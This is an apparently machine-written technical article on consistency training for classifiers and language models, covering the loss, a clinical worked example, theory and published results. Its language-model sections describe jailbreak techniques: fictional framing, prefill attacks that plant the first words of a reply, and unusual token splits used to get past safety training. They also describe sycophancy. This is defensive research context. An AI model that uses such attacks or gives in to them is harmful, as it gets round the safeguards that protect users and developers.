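# Consistency training under harmless input changes: how it makes models stable, and when it makes them miss real differences

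## What consistency training is for

Consistency training trains a machine-learning model to give the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing. The model processes an input and an altered copy, such as a sentence and the same sentence with a spelling mistake, and the training procedure penalises any difference between the two outputs. Researchers developed the technique in the 2010s for image classifiers, when collecting labelled images was the main expense. They have since applied it to text classifiers and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to stop typos, rewordings and irrelevant remarks from changing an answer. But some small alterations do change the correct answer, and a model that ignores those is wrong.

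A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer to an input. Suppose a clinic uses one to sort short notes into "urgent" and "routine". Given the note "Patient reports no chest pain", the model might output 95% for "routine" and 5% for "urgent", so the clinic would treat the note as routine. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers that training sets. For each example whose correct answer is known, a formula called the loss gives a number that grows as the probability on the correct answer shrinks. With the most common loss, a probability of 95% on the correct answer gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives about 3. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

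This loss scores each example by itself. No part of it compares the output for one note with the output for a near copy, so a model can end up right about a sentence and wrong about the same sentence with two letters swapped. Consider three versions of the clinic's note:

- "Patient reports no chest pain."
- "Pateint reports no chest pain."
- "Patient reports chest pain."

The misspelled note means the same as the original, so the model should still answer "routine". The note without "no" means the opposite, so the model should switch to "urgent". The typo swaps two letters and the other edit removes two letters and a space, so the size of an edit does not show whether the answer should change. Large edits can also be harmless. "According to the patient, there has been no pain in the chest" rewrites most of the note, but the correct answer is still "routine".

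### Two opposite errors

A benign perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, like the typo but unlike the loss of "no". When the input changes, a model shows invariance if its behaviour stays the same and sensitivity if its behaviour changes too. Either can be right or wrong, depending on whether the correct answer changed.

| | The correct answer stays the same ("Pateint") | The correct answer changes ("no" disappears) |
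|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its answer | Right | Excessive invariance |
| The model changes its answer | Oversensitivity | Right, if the new answer is the correct one |

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described two errors in image classifiers, which can be "too sensitive" to irrelevant changes and "too invariant" to relevant ones. On standard datasets of handwritten digits and photographs, they could alter the part of almost any image that determined its class without changing the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer.

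Language models make both errors. Typos easily provoke oversensitivity. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, answered 82.10% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test, but only 74.85% when one word in twenty had a single wrong character. With typos in three quarters of the words, accuracy fell to 68.78%, so more than half of the total drop had already occurred at one word in twenty. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) inserted typos into patients' messages and asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home. The typos changed the advice in about 7% of cases, and dramatic or colloquial wording changed it in about 13%.

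*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the study of excessive invariance that comes closest to the case of the missing "no". The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted "not" or a similar expression, and checked whether the answer changed. For example, a model fails if it still answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answers between 37% and 71% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Luna at about 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. A person might also read these odd questions as typos, so the figures probably overstate how often the same models would overlook a "no" in a clinical note, but they are too high for the odd wording alone to explain.

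The typo and negation results show that both errors occur in models as developers release them, but neither set of results came from testing consistency training. The training may reduce one error by increasing the other. There is a precedent in a related technique. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately chosen pixel changes were more vulnerable than classifiers without that training to edits that changed the true label but not the prediction.

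### What counts as benign

Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. If a user writes "I am 74" before asking for 12 times 9, the answer should still be 108. But the same words before a question about the dose of a sleeping pill may change the right answer. So no single list of harmless changes will work for every task.

In drug safety, one such detail can change the correct answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses published prescribing rules that apply only under stated conditions, such as an age range, a level of kidney function or pregnancy. It tests models on pairs of cases in which changing one of these details makes the rule begin or cease to apply. On average, 28 models answered 63.6% of ordinary rule-following questions correctly and 45.1% of the questions built around a changed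 detail. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of the problem. The pairs are a better measure. The average model got both cases right in 20% of them, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 48.3%. Models did well when the changed detail called for a familiar warning and badly when it should have removed one. Often a model mentioned the changed detail in its explanation but kept the old warning in its final answer.

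In other medical questions, a patient detail is noise. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases in which they had swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewritten the complaint in a more emotional or more hesitant tone. Before changing gender, they discarded every case that contained gender-specific medical terms, because the swap could have changed the right advice. Their labelling oracle, the literature's term for whatever determines the correct answer for any input, was a panel of ten physicians. Three physicians assessed each case, and none saw two versions of the same patient.

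That design gives a workable definition, in which an edit is harmless if the majority of physicians recommend the same thing before and after it. On the cases that passed this test, the physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. As Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two descriptions are clinically equivalent. A patient who sounds more anxious may be giving a doctor real information, even if it does not change the decision to order a test.

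The matter is harder for language models because they have no single task. A chatbot may handle the arithmetic question and the sleeping-pill question within a minute of each other. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency by scoring groups of related answers together as well as one answer at a time. One family of constraints they propose is invariance, which means that a model should respond in the same way to a question and its paraphrase, and that some questions should get the same response whatever the user's race, gender or social background.

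They write that language models "derive much of their power from inferring user attributes", and they ask for invariance to a user's background only where it has no bearing on the task. For other cases they describe a different constraint, under which answers agree within a group of users and differ between groups whose values differ. The user should state the group, they say, and the model should not infer it from protected attributes. The proposal therefore requires sorting requests into those where a personal detail matters and those where it does not.

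Pres and colleagues suggest that a task-specific check or another language model could decide whether two paraphrased prompts are equivalent. This is probably good enough for two wordings of a trivia question. It is less safe for the clinic's notes, because a judging model that overlooked the missing "no" would label two opposite notes as equivalent, and the training would then teach the clinic's model to treat them alike. Yoon and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a model would judge such pairs reliably, although they tested how models answer rather than how they judge. Pres and colleagues favour consistency training, but they call it an open empirical question when the method improves robustness and when it produces "harmful rigidity".

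### From unlabelled images to language models

Consistency training began as a way to train models with fewer labels. In semi-supervised learning, a developer has a few examples with known answers and many without. A consistency penalty can use the examples without answers because it only compares the model's predictions on two versions of the same input, whereas an ordinary loss needs a known answer.

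Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each training image through a network several times. On each pass they randomly cropped or rotated the image, or switched off parts of the network, and then penalised the squared differences between the predictions. They reasoned that an image belongs to the same class however it is cropped. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, using only the randomness inside the network, the penalty cut the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%. With labels for all 60,000 training images it made almost no difference, 0.32% against 0.29%.

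They also noticed that a network that outputs the same probabilities for every image has a consistency penalty of zero but is useless, which is the extreme case of excessive invariance. To prevent this, they added another loss that pushes the network to favour one class for each image. Pres and colleagues warn of a version of the same problem in language models, where a model can avoid most contradictions by giving overcautious answers.

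Laine and Aila's *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) described a similar scheme, the Π-model, which compares two passes of the same input under different random conditions. Laine and Aila kept the weight of the penalty low at first so that the labelled examples dominated early training. Early methods of this kind mostly used simple alterations, such as random pixel noise or slight shifts of the picture.

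Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the penalty, in their case a divergence between the two predicted distributions, but changed the alterations. They argued that the quality of the altered copies mattered most, and that good alterations are diverse, giving the model many forms of the same content, and valid, preserving the original's correct label. For text they used back-translation, in which software translates a sentence from English into French and back, usually producing a paraphrase. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, a model trained with 20 labelled reviews and many unlabelled ones reached an error rate of 4.20%. The best earlier result they cite was 4.32%, from a model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. Much of this performance came from pretraining, since the same pretrained network reached 6.50% with 20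 labels and no consistency penalty. When the network was not pretrained, the penalty lowered the error from 43.27% to 25.23%, which is still about one review in four.

More diverse alterations are less likely to be valid, because changing more of a text is more likely to change its meaning. Xie and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with a setting for how much randomness the translation software used. At the lowest setting, the paraphrases were valid but identical to one another, and at the highest they were varied but barely readable. Values a little below the highest worked best.

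For sorting encyclopedia articles by topic, they used another alteration, which replaces uninformative words with other uninformative words and tends to keep the keywords. It identifies keywords with a score that is high for a word frequent in one text and rare in the collection as a whole. This works for topics because an article about a football club is still about the club when its small words change, but the same alteration may not be valid for another task. "No" is a common word and would usually get a low score, so in the clinic's notes the procedure could replace "no" and keep "chest" and "pain". The penalty would then push the model to give the altered note the old answer.

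The purpose of consistency training changed when it reached language models. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trace their work back to Xie and colleagues, but they had enough labels and instead wanted models to resist cues that should not matter, such as a user's stated opinion on a factual question or a fictional frame around a dangerous request. They paired a clean prompt, which is the request alone, with a wrapped prompt, which adds the cue. In one of their two methods, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt, with no divergence penalty. The other method penalises differences between the model's internal activations on the two prompts. Both methods use the model's own behaviour on the clean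 prompt as the target, so if the training works, a model that gets the clean question wrong will get the wrapped one wrong in the same way.

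## How the divergence penalty works

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, sets out a recent version of consistency training for image classifiers. Leaving aside one extra term, each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the model's probabilities p(x) for an input x whose correct answer is y.
2. Make an altered copy x′, in Khazem's case by adding faint noise and blur, and compute p(x′) with the same parameters.
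3. Compute the ordinary loss on x.
4. Compute the divergence between p(x) and p(x′), a number for how far apart the two distributions are.
5. Multiply the divergence by a penalty weight, λ, add the result to the ordinary loss, and adjust the parameters to lower the total.

For one example, the total loss is

L = CE(x, y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions p and q answer by answer:

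KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. KL is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (Khazem's extra term penalises the model when its score for the correct answer does not lead the runner-up by a set margin.)

### A worked example

Suppose the clinic's model gives "Patient reports no chest pain" 90% for "routine" and 10% for "urgent", and gives the copy that begins "Pateint" 60% and 40%. It answers "routine" both times, but the probabilities differ:

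KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.226

The cross-entropy on the clean note is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With λ = 1, the total loss is about 0.33, and about two thirds of it comes from the divergence penalty for the typo.

To lower that total, training changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the clean prediction stays fixed, the gradient of the penalty on the logits of x′ is simply the difference between the two predictions:

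p(x′) − p(x) = (0.6 − 0.9, 0.4 − 0.1) = (−0.3, +0.3)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss, so training moves the opposite way, raising the logit for "routine" and lowering the one for "urgent". If training could subtract this gradient directly from the two logits, the misspelled note would go from 60% to about 73% "routine". In practice, training adjusts parameters that all inputs share, so the change is usually smaller and also affects other notes.

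Now suppose x′ is "Patient reports chest pain" and the model again gives it 60% and 40%. The penalty is still 0.226 and the gradient is still (−0.3, +0.3), so training again moves the note towards "routine", which is now the wrong answer. The loss doesn't include the correct answer for x′, so a typo and a reversal of meaning get the same penalty if the model's outputs are the same. The method relies on x and x′ having the same correct answer. Xie and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their theoretical analysis, and Pres and colleagues build it into their definition of a paraphrase.

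A label on the altered note can counteract the penalty. If the training data also contain "Patient reports chest pain" with the answer "urgent", the cross-entropy on that note has a gradient of (+0.6, −0.6), which is twice as large as the penalty's gradient at λ = 1 and points the opposite way. With the clean prediction held at 90% and 10%, the two gradients cancel when the probability of "urgent" is (1 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ). That is 55% at λ = 1 and 40% at λ = 2. Above λ = 1.25, the model would classify the note as routine even though it was trained on the correct label, "urgent".

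### What a small divergence guarantees

The KL penalty also limits how much the prediction can change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

In the example, the left side is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and the right side is √(2 × 0.226) ≈ 0.673, so the bound holds by about 0.07. Khazem uses the inequality to argue that training on the penalty lowers the average change in the model's predictions under noise and blur.

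The bound can also show when an answer cannot change. If there are two possible answers and the model puts 90% on "routine", it has to shift at least 40 percentage points to the other answer to switch, which makes the left side at least 0.8. By Pinsker's inequality, that requires a KL of at least 0.32, so any smaller divergence guarantees the same answer for both notes. The clinic wants this if the altered note contains a typo, but if the note has lost its "no", the same guarantee makes the answer wrong, given that the model is right about the original.

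The penalty measures stability only on the altered copies that are compared. A low average penalty over randomly altered images does not rule out a rare alteration that changes the answer, so Khazem treats the penalty as an empirical stand-in for stability. Certified robustness is stronger because it mathematically guarantees that no change within a stated size alters the prediction.

### Collapse to a single answer

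Sajjadi and colleagues noticed that a model that makes the same prediction for every input has a penalty of zero. If λ is large enough, such a model can have a lower total loss than a more accurate one. Suppose four in five of the clinic's notes are routine, and a useless model outputs 80% "routine" and 20% "urgent" for all of them. Its total loss is just its average cross-entropy, about 0.50. A model with the worked example's figures on every note has a total loss of 0.33 at λ = 1, which is lower, but 0.56 at λ = 2, which is higher. Training would normally find a model better than either, one that is right about the clean notes and stable under typos. But the penalty is near zero for both that model and the useless one, so only the cross-entropy favours the better model.

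*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about medical images, at first with only a consistency penalty on pairs of paraphrased questions. After one pass through the data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. The penalty was zero because both paraphrases always received the same answer. When the researchers added a loss that rewarded correct answers, the model again distinguished positive from negative cases and was still more consistent than before training.

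Total collapse is easy to notice because accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Partial collapse would be harder to notice, because a model could ignore one kind of detail, such as negation, and lose little accuracy on a dataset where that detail seldom decides the answer.

### Choosing the copies and the weight

Because the loss contains no check on x′, the choice of alteration largely determines what the model learns to ignore. Khazem uses mild, random noise and blur. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) describes stability training, which also uses random noise, and TRADES, which compares a clean image with a copy that an algorithm has altered to mislead the model. Misleading copies make the penalty act on the changes to which the model is most sensitive. If the algorithm can make large enough changes, some of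 them should change the answer.

Some developers apply the penalty only where the model is confident about the clean input. For image datasets, Xie and colleagues skipped examples where the model's top probability was below 80% or 50%, depending on the dataset. They also sharpened the target, which turns a prediction of 90% and 10% into about 99.6% and 0.4%. The confidence filter removes inputs with uncertain predictions, but it does not remove invalid copies. The clinic's model gives "no chest pain" a 90% probability of being "routine", so the pair would pass the filter, and the penalty would push the prediction for the note without "no" towards 99.6% "routine".

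Published values of λ differ by a factor of 24. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) used 12, following *AugMix* (2019), which compares an image with two altered copies. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the distributions lie from their average.

| Source | Altered input | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazem | Images with noise and blur | KL | 0.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | Strongly altered images, paraphrased text | Cross-entropy against the clean prediction | 1 in most experiments |
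| Nandi and colleagues | Images with different kinds of random noise | KL | 2 or 3 |
| *How to augment your ViTs?* | Two altered copies of each image | JS | 12 |

These weights are not directly comparable because JS and KL divergence have different scales. In the worked example, the average of the two distributions is (0.75, 0.25), and the JS divergence is about 0.063, against 0.226 for KL. If the clean prediction stays fixed, the JS penalty's gradient on x′ is about 0.08, against 0.3 for KL. So a weight of 12 on JS gives a gradient about seven times as large as a weight of 0.5 on KL, although the weight itself is 24 times as large.

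A larger weight usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Nandi and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs with and without their penalty, at a weight of 3. The penalty raised the average certified radius, the size of change within which the prediction provably stays the same, from 0.570 to 0.742. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.77% to 59.30%. Khazem chose a weight of 0.5 on one image dataset and kept it for all the others. Reusing a weight this way is reasonable when the alteration is faint noise, which rarely changes what a picture shows. It would be riskier for text, where the share of altered copies with a different correct answer depends heavily on the task.

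### Which prediction moves

The worked example held the clean prediction fixed while the prediction for x′ moved towards it. A developer has to arrange this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training software treat p(x) as a constant. Without it, the penalty also has a gradient on the logits of x, about (+0.16, −0.16) in the example, which moves the prediction for the clean note towards the 60% predicted for the version with the typo. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the other way but is smaller, at (−0.10, +0.10), so at λ = 1 the model would become less sure of a right answer.

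Gong, Wang and Liu (2020), in *AlphaMatch*, report that earlier methods of this kind stop the gradient because it works better in practice. They think this is probably because information then passes only from the clean input to the altered one, though they call a full explanation an open question. But with the gradient stopped, the target changes after every update, so the steps do not minimise any fixed loss, and training may not settle. When Gong and colleagues trained Xie and colleagues' method for many iterations with few labels, its performance tended to get much worse.

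Papers differ on whether to stop the gradient through one side of the penalty. *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification* (2022) does so and argues that otherwise the two sides can collapse together. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) deliberately lets the gradient flow through both. Stopping the gradient may make collapse less likely but cannot rule it out, because a model that always gives the same answer still has a penalty of zero.

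The choice of divergence matters most when the two predictions are far apart. Suppose the model correctly gives the note without "no" a 99.9% probability of "urgent". KL from the clean prediction is then about 5.9, while JS is about 0.52 and can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. If the clean side stays fixed, the KL gradient on this note is about 0.9, three times its size in the worked example, while the JS gradient is only about 0.003. KL therefore has the largest gradient on the pairs the model separates most sharply, where JS has almost none. This means JS does little to undo what a model has already learned about "no", but it would also do little to correct a typo that had flipped the model's answer with the same confidence.

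### Outputs, written answers and activations

The penalty need not compare probabilities. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss as the average of

d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions or treatments of the same input, f is whatever the developer wants to keep the same, and d is a measure of distance. In the classifier methods above, f is the set of output probabilities and d is a divergence. Language models offer other choices of f, because they write an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and compute many intermediate numbers on the way.

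**Written answers.** Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), trains a model to give its own clean-prompt answer, y, to the wrapped prompt. The loss is the ordinary one for training on text, summed over the tokens of the answer:

L_BCT = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

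The formula contains no divergence, but averaged over many sampled answers, its gradient is the same as that of a KL penalty with the clean side fixed. In the clinic example, the model writes "routine" for the clean note nine times in ten, and training on that answer gives the wrapped note a gradient of (−0.4, +0.4). One time in ten it writes "urgent", which gives (+0.6, −0.6). The average is (−0.3, +0.3), the same as the KL gradient. Africa and Mani use the name BCT for a version that compares the probabilities directly, so two studies of "BCT" may have used different losses.

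If cues usually point to wrong answers, training can teach a model to avoid the cued answer instead of ignoring the cue. Chua and colleagues pointed each cue at a randomly chosen option, so the cue was sometimes right and the model gained nothing by avoiding it. In the sycophancy training of Irpan and colleagues, the user always prefers an incorrect option, so the suggested answer is rarely the target and a model could lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests.

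**Activations.** Activation consistency training (ACT) is the method in which Irpan and colleagues match internal activations. Each layer of a language model adds to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. ACT takes the squared distance between these lists on the two prompts:

L_ACT = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − sg[h₀(clean)]‖²

h comes from the model in training, h₀ from the model before training, and sg is the stop-gradient. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. If a cue comes after the question, the shared ending may be very short, leaving ACT few tokens to compare.

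Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying the clean prompt's activations into a small model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without copying. Copying at a single layer gave only 65%, so ACT covers every layer. They set ACT's loss weight at 0.0001, compared with 1 for BCT, because even small gradients on activations can change behaviour a lot.

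Fixing the targets before training partly protects both methods against collapse, because a model that gave every prompt the same answer would no longer match its earlier answers or activations. But neither loss trains the model on the clean prompt as an input, so neither directly preserves its behaviour on clean prompts. Chua and colleagues made half of their training data ordinary instructions, with answers from the same model, to maintain its general ability.

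**MLP states and attention.** Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two targets inside the layers. Each layer has an attention part, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. MLPCT penalises one minus the cosine of the angle between the MLP's intermediate values on the two prompts. AttCT penalises the JS divergence between the two prompts' attention weights, which sum to one for each token and so form a probability distribution. Gautam, Shah and colleagues compared seven losses for attention and chose JS because it trained most smoothly and stays finite when a token has zero weight on one prompt but not the other. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also test RMCT, which compares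 how often the model gives an answer across repeated samples.

What a method compares limits which differences it can reduce. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", so that the model continues in that vein. Activations and attention weights at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those on the prompt are the same with or without the planted words. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT therefore had almost nothing to train on, whereas BCT, which trains on the output after the planted words, reduced the success of these attacks to zero.

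## What theory says about when the penalty helps and when it hurts

A consistency penalty can make a model more accurate even when the two inputs have different correct answers, as long as the training labels are noisy enough.

Suppose a model scores the urgency of a note as a number, and a and b are two versions of one note. Their true scores differ by δ. The model has one training label for each version, y(a) and y(b), and each label is the true score plus random noise with variance σ². Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the gap between the two predictions:

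(f(a) − y(a))² + (f(b) − y(b))² + λ(f(a) − f(b))²

The penalty depends only on the gap between the two predictions, so their average stays equal to the average of the two labels. If G is the gap between the labels, g the gap between the predictions, and λ the penalty weight, the loss reduces to (g − G)²/2 + λg², which is smallest at g = G / (1 + 2λ). The model therefore predicts the full label gap at λ = 0 and a third of it at λ = 1.

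With s = 1 / (1 + 2λ), the expected squared error of the predicted gap is

(1 − s)²δ² + 2s²σ²

The first term is the cost of shrinking a real difference. The second is the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest at λ = σ²/δ². For σ = 0.5, the errors are:

| λ | True scores differ by 1 | True scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

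If the true scores are equal, a larger penalty is always better. If they differ by 1, a penalty weight of 0.25 is best, and any weight above 1 is worse than no penalty.

The best penalty weight also depends on how much data the model has. With 100 labels for each version, the noise in each version's average label has a variance of 0.0025, and the error without a penalty is 0.005. A weight of 0.25, which was best with one label each, gives an error of 0.113, more than 20 times the error without a penalty.

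A real training set mixes both kinds of pair under a single λ. Suppose the true scores differ by 1 in one pair out of ten and are equal in the rest, again with one label for each version. The λ that minimises the average error is then 2.5, which cuts it from 0.50 to 0.08. But on the pairs with a real difference, the error rises from 0.50 to 0.71. A developer who tunes λ for the best overall score can therefore end up with a model that does worse on the notes where the change removed a "no". A real model might do better, because it can learn from other notes that "no" matters, whereas the example treats each pair separately.

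### When the correct answer never changes

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, give a condition under which invariance costs nothing with unlimited data. If B(x) is the set of altered versions of an input x, and f\* is the true function, the condition is

f\*(x) = f\*(x̃) for every x̃ in B(x)

The condition is that the true answer stays the same under every alteration of an input. Their theorem concerns adversarial training, which trains a model on the alteration of each input that makes it err most. Under this condition, the true function has the same loss on the worst alteration as on the original, because its output does not change. Any other function's worst-case loss is at least as large as its ordinary loss, which is at least as large as the true function's. So the true function is the best solution with or without adversarial training,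 as long as the model is flexible enough to represent it.

A similar argument applies to the divergence penalty. The true probabilities minimise the average cross-entropy. If they are the same for x and x′, they also make the penalty zero, its lowest possible value, so they minimise the total loss at any λ.

However, the penalty needs a stricter version of the condition. For a classifier, the theorem on adversarial training only requires that the most likely answer stay the same. A divergence penalty compares whole distributions, so the probability of every answer must stay the same. Suppose 5% of patients whose notes read "no chest pain" need urgent care, compared with 30% of those whose notes read "no chest pain since this morning". "Routine" is the likelier answer for both groups, but the penalty pulls the model's predicted probabilities for them together, so the model understates the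 risk for the second group.

When the condition holds and data are limited, the penalty can help a great deal. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, analysed a linear model with d features and N training examples whose labels have noise variance σ². If the alterations vary the input in d′ independent directions that do not affect the answer, and the model must give the same output for every copy, its expected excess error is

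(d − d′)σ² / N

The constraint in effect removes d′ features from the problem. With 30 features, 50 examples, a noise variance of 1 and alterations in 25 directions (d′ = 25), the error is 0.1. Yang and colleagues compared this with the simpler method of adding the altered copies to the training data under the original labels. That method gives an error between 0.1 and 0.6, depending on the alterations, because the model still has to learn all 30 weights.

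They also have a result for neural network classifiers. It assumes that no alteration moves an input into another class, and that any small group of examples in a class shares altered versions with enough other examples in that class. Given plenty of unlabelled examples, the number of labelled ones the network needs then depends on the number of classes and hardly at all on the size of the network. Shared versions link examples, and labels spread along these links, so a single bad link is more serious than a single bad label. If the alterations connect "no chest pain" to "chest pain", the label "routine" can spread to the urgent notes.

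### What can still go wrong with limited data

Even when every alteration is harmless, invariance can raise the error on ordinary inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues built a problem in which most inputs are whole numbers, a few are slightly above or below a whole number, and the correct answer is the nearest whole number, so the graph of the true function looks like a staircase. A straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly, and ordinary training on 40 examples finds something close to that line and has low error. Training for invariance has to fit a flat step around each example, and the resulting curve has large errors where there are no examples. With 25,000 examples, the invariant model has the lower error.

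This harm appears even without label noise (σ = 0), because invariance requires a more complicated function, which takes more examples to learn. When Raghunathan and colleagues flattened the staircase so that the correct answer was the same everywhere, invariance helped at every sample size by cancelling noise, as it does in the two-input example when δ = 0. Their experiments on small photographs fit the same pattern. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy, but by less as the training set grew.

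A year later the same group reduced the problem to a model with three weights in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020). In a version with illustrative numbers, a linear model multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results, and the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. An altered copy, (1, 1, 0), has the same correct answer.

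Many sets of weights fit the one example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Fitting the copy as well forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are (½, ½, 1). A penalty strong enough to make the two outputs equal would give the same weights. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

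Whether the model gets better or worse depends on the inputs it later receives. If the first two features both have variance 1, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature instead has variance 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. So training on a harmless copy can teach the model a true fact about one combination of features and still make it wrong about a feature that matters more.

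Both papers recommend a remedy that uses unlabelled data. A model trained in the ordinary way first labels extra inputs, and a second model then trains for invariance on the original and newly labelled data. For linear regression without label noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never does worse than ordinary training on unaltered inputs.

*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) shows that in linear regression, enforcing invariance can hurt even if the true function is invariant. This can happen when the features the model may use are strongly correlated with those it must ignore, likely because an irrelevant feature can stand in for a relevant one that the model has not yet learned well. In the same analysis, adding altered copies always helps when the model has few parameters relative to the data, but can hurt when it has many, as neural networks usually do.

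### A case where the condition holds by construction

Before a language model processes a text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, normally the same way every time. The same text can be split in other ways. For example, "river" may be a single token, but it can also be split into "riv" and "er" if the vocabulary contains both. The choice of split changes neither what a person reads nor what the right reply is, but it does affect the model, and attackers have used unusual splits to get past safety training.

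Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, prove two propositions about training on randomly chosen cuts. The first concerns the text that the model has to predict. If that text arrives in a random cut, the model must guess the cut as well as the words. Since no model can foresee a random choice, the lowest loss it can reach rises:

lowest loss = entropy of the text + entropy of the cut given the text

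Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If a text has eight equally likely cuts, their entropy is ln 8, so the lowest possible loss rises by about 2.1. The best solution changes too, because the ideal model now writes its own answers in random cuts.

The second proposition applies when only the prompt is cut into tokens at random and the reply is cut normally. The lowest possible loss is then the entropy of the reply given the prompt's text, as in ordinary training, because the random cut depends only on the prompt and so adds no information about the reply. To reach that loss, the model has to give the correct probabilities for every cut of the prompt, so the probabilities must be the same for all cuts. This is the invariance condition again, but here no human has to check the copies, because they all contain identical text. The one exception would be a question about the tokens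 themselves, such as how many a message contains.

The guarantee assumes that the model learns from true replies, but the consistency training in the same paper, one version of which uses a KL penalty, teaches the model to copy its own earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. Even if the best solution is unchanged, a short training run may not reach it, and models in the paper's fine-tuning experiments lost some accuracy on standard tests. The most important limit is that the guarantee depends on the text staying the same, so it does not cover typos or paraphrases.

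### When some copies change the answer

Yang and colleagues also studied alterations that sometimes change the label. They argue that it is reasonable to make λ as large as possible if all alterations are harmless, but that λ has to be finite otherwise. In one of their simulations, ten of 30 features determine the answer, and the altered copies add noise to 24 features, including four of those ten. The best λ was 3.2, and with that value the penalty beat training on the copies with their original labels.

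Adding a bad copy to the training data, such as "Patient reports chest pain" labeled "routine", gives the model a false label, and the resulting bias remains no matter how much data the model has. The penalty attaches no label to the copy. For linear regression, Yang and colleagues proved that the penalty's excess error goes to zero as data accumulate, provided that λ stays at its best value. In practice, a developer has to find that value by measuring error on a test set, which may contain few of the inputs that the penalty harms.

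They then tested the penalty on 10,000 labelled photographs from 100 classes, using the distance between the two predictions in place of a divergence:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
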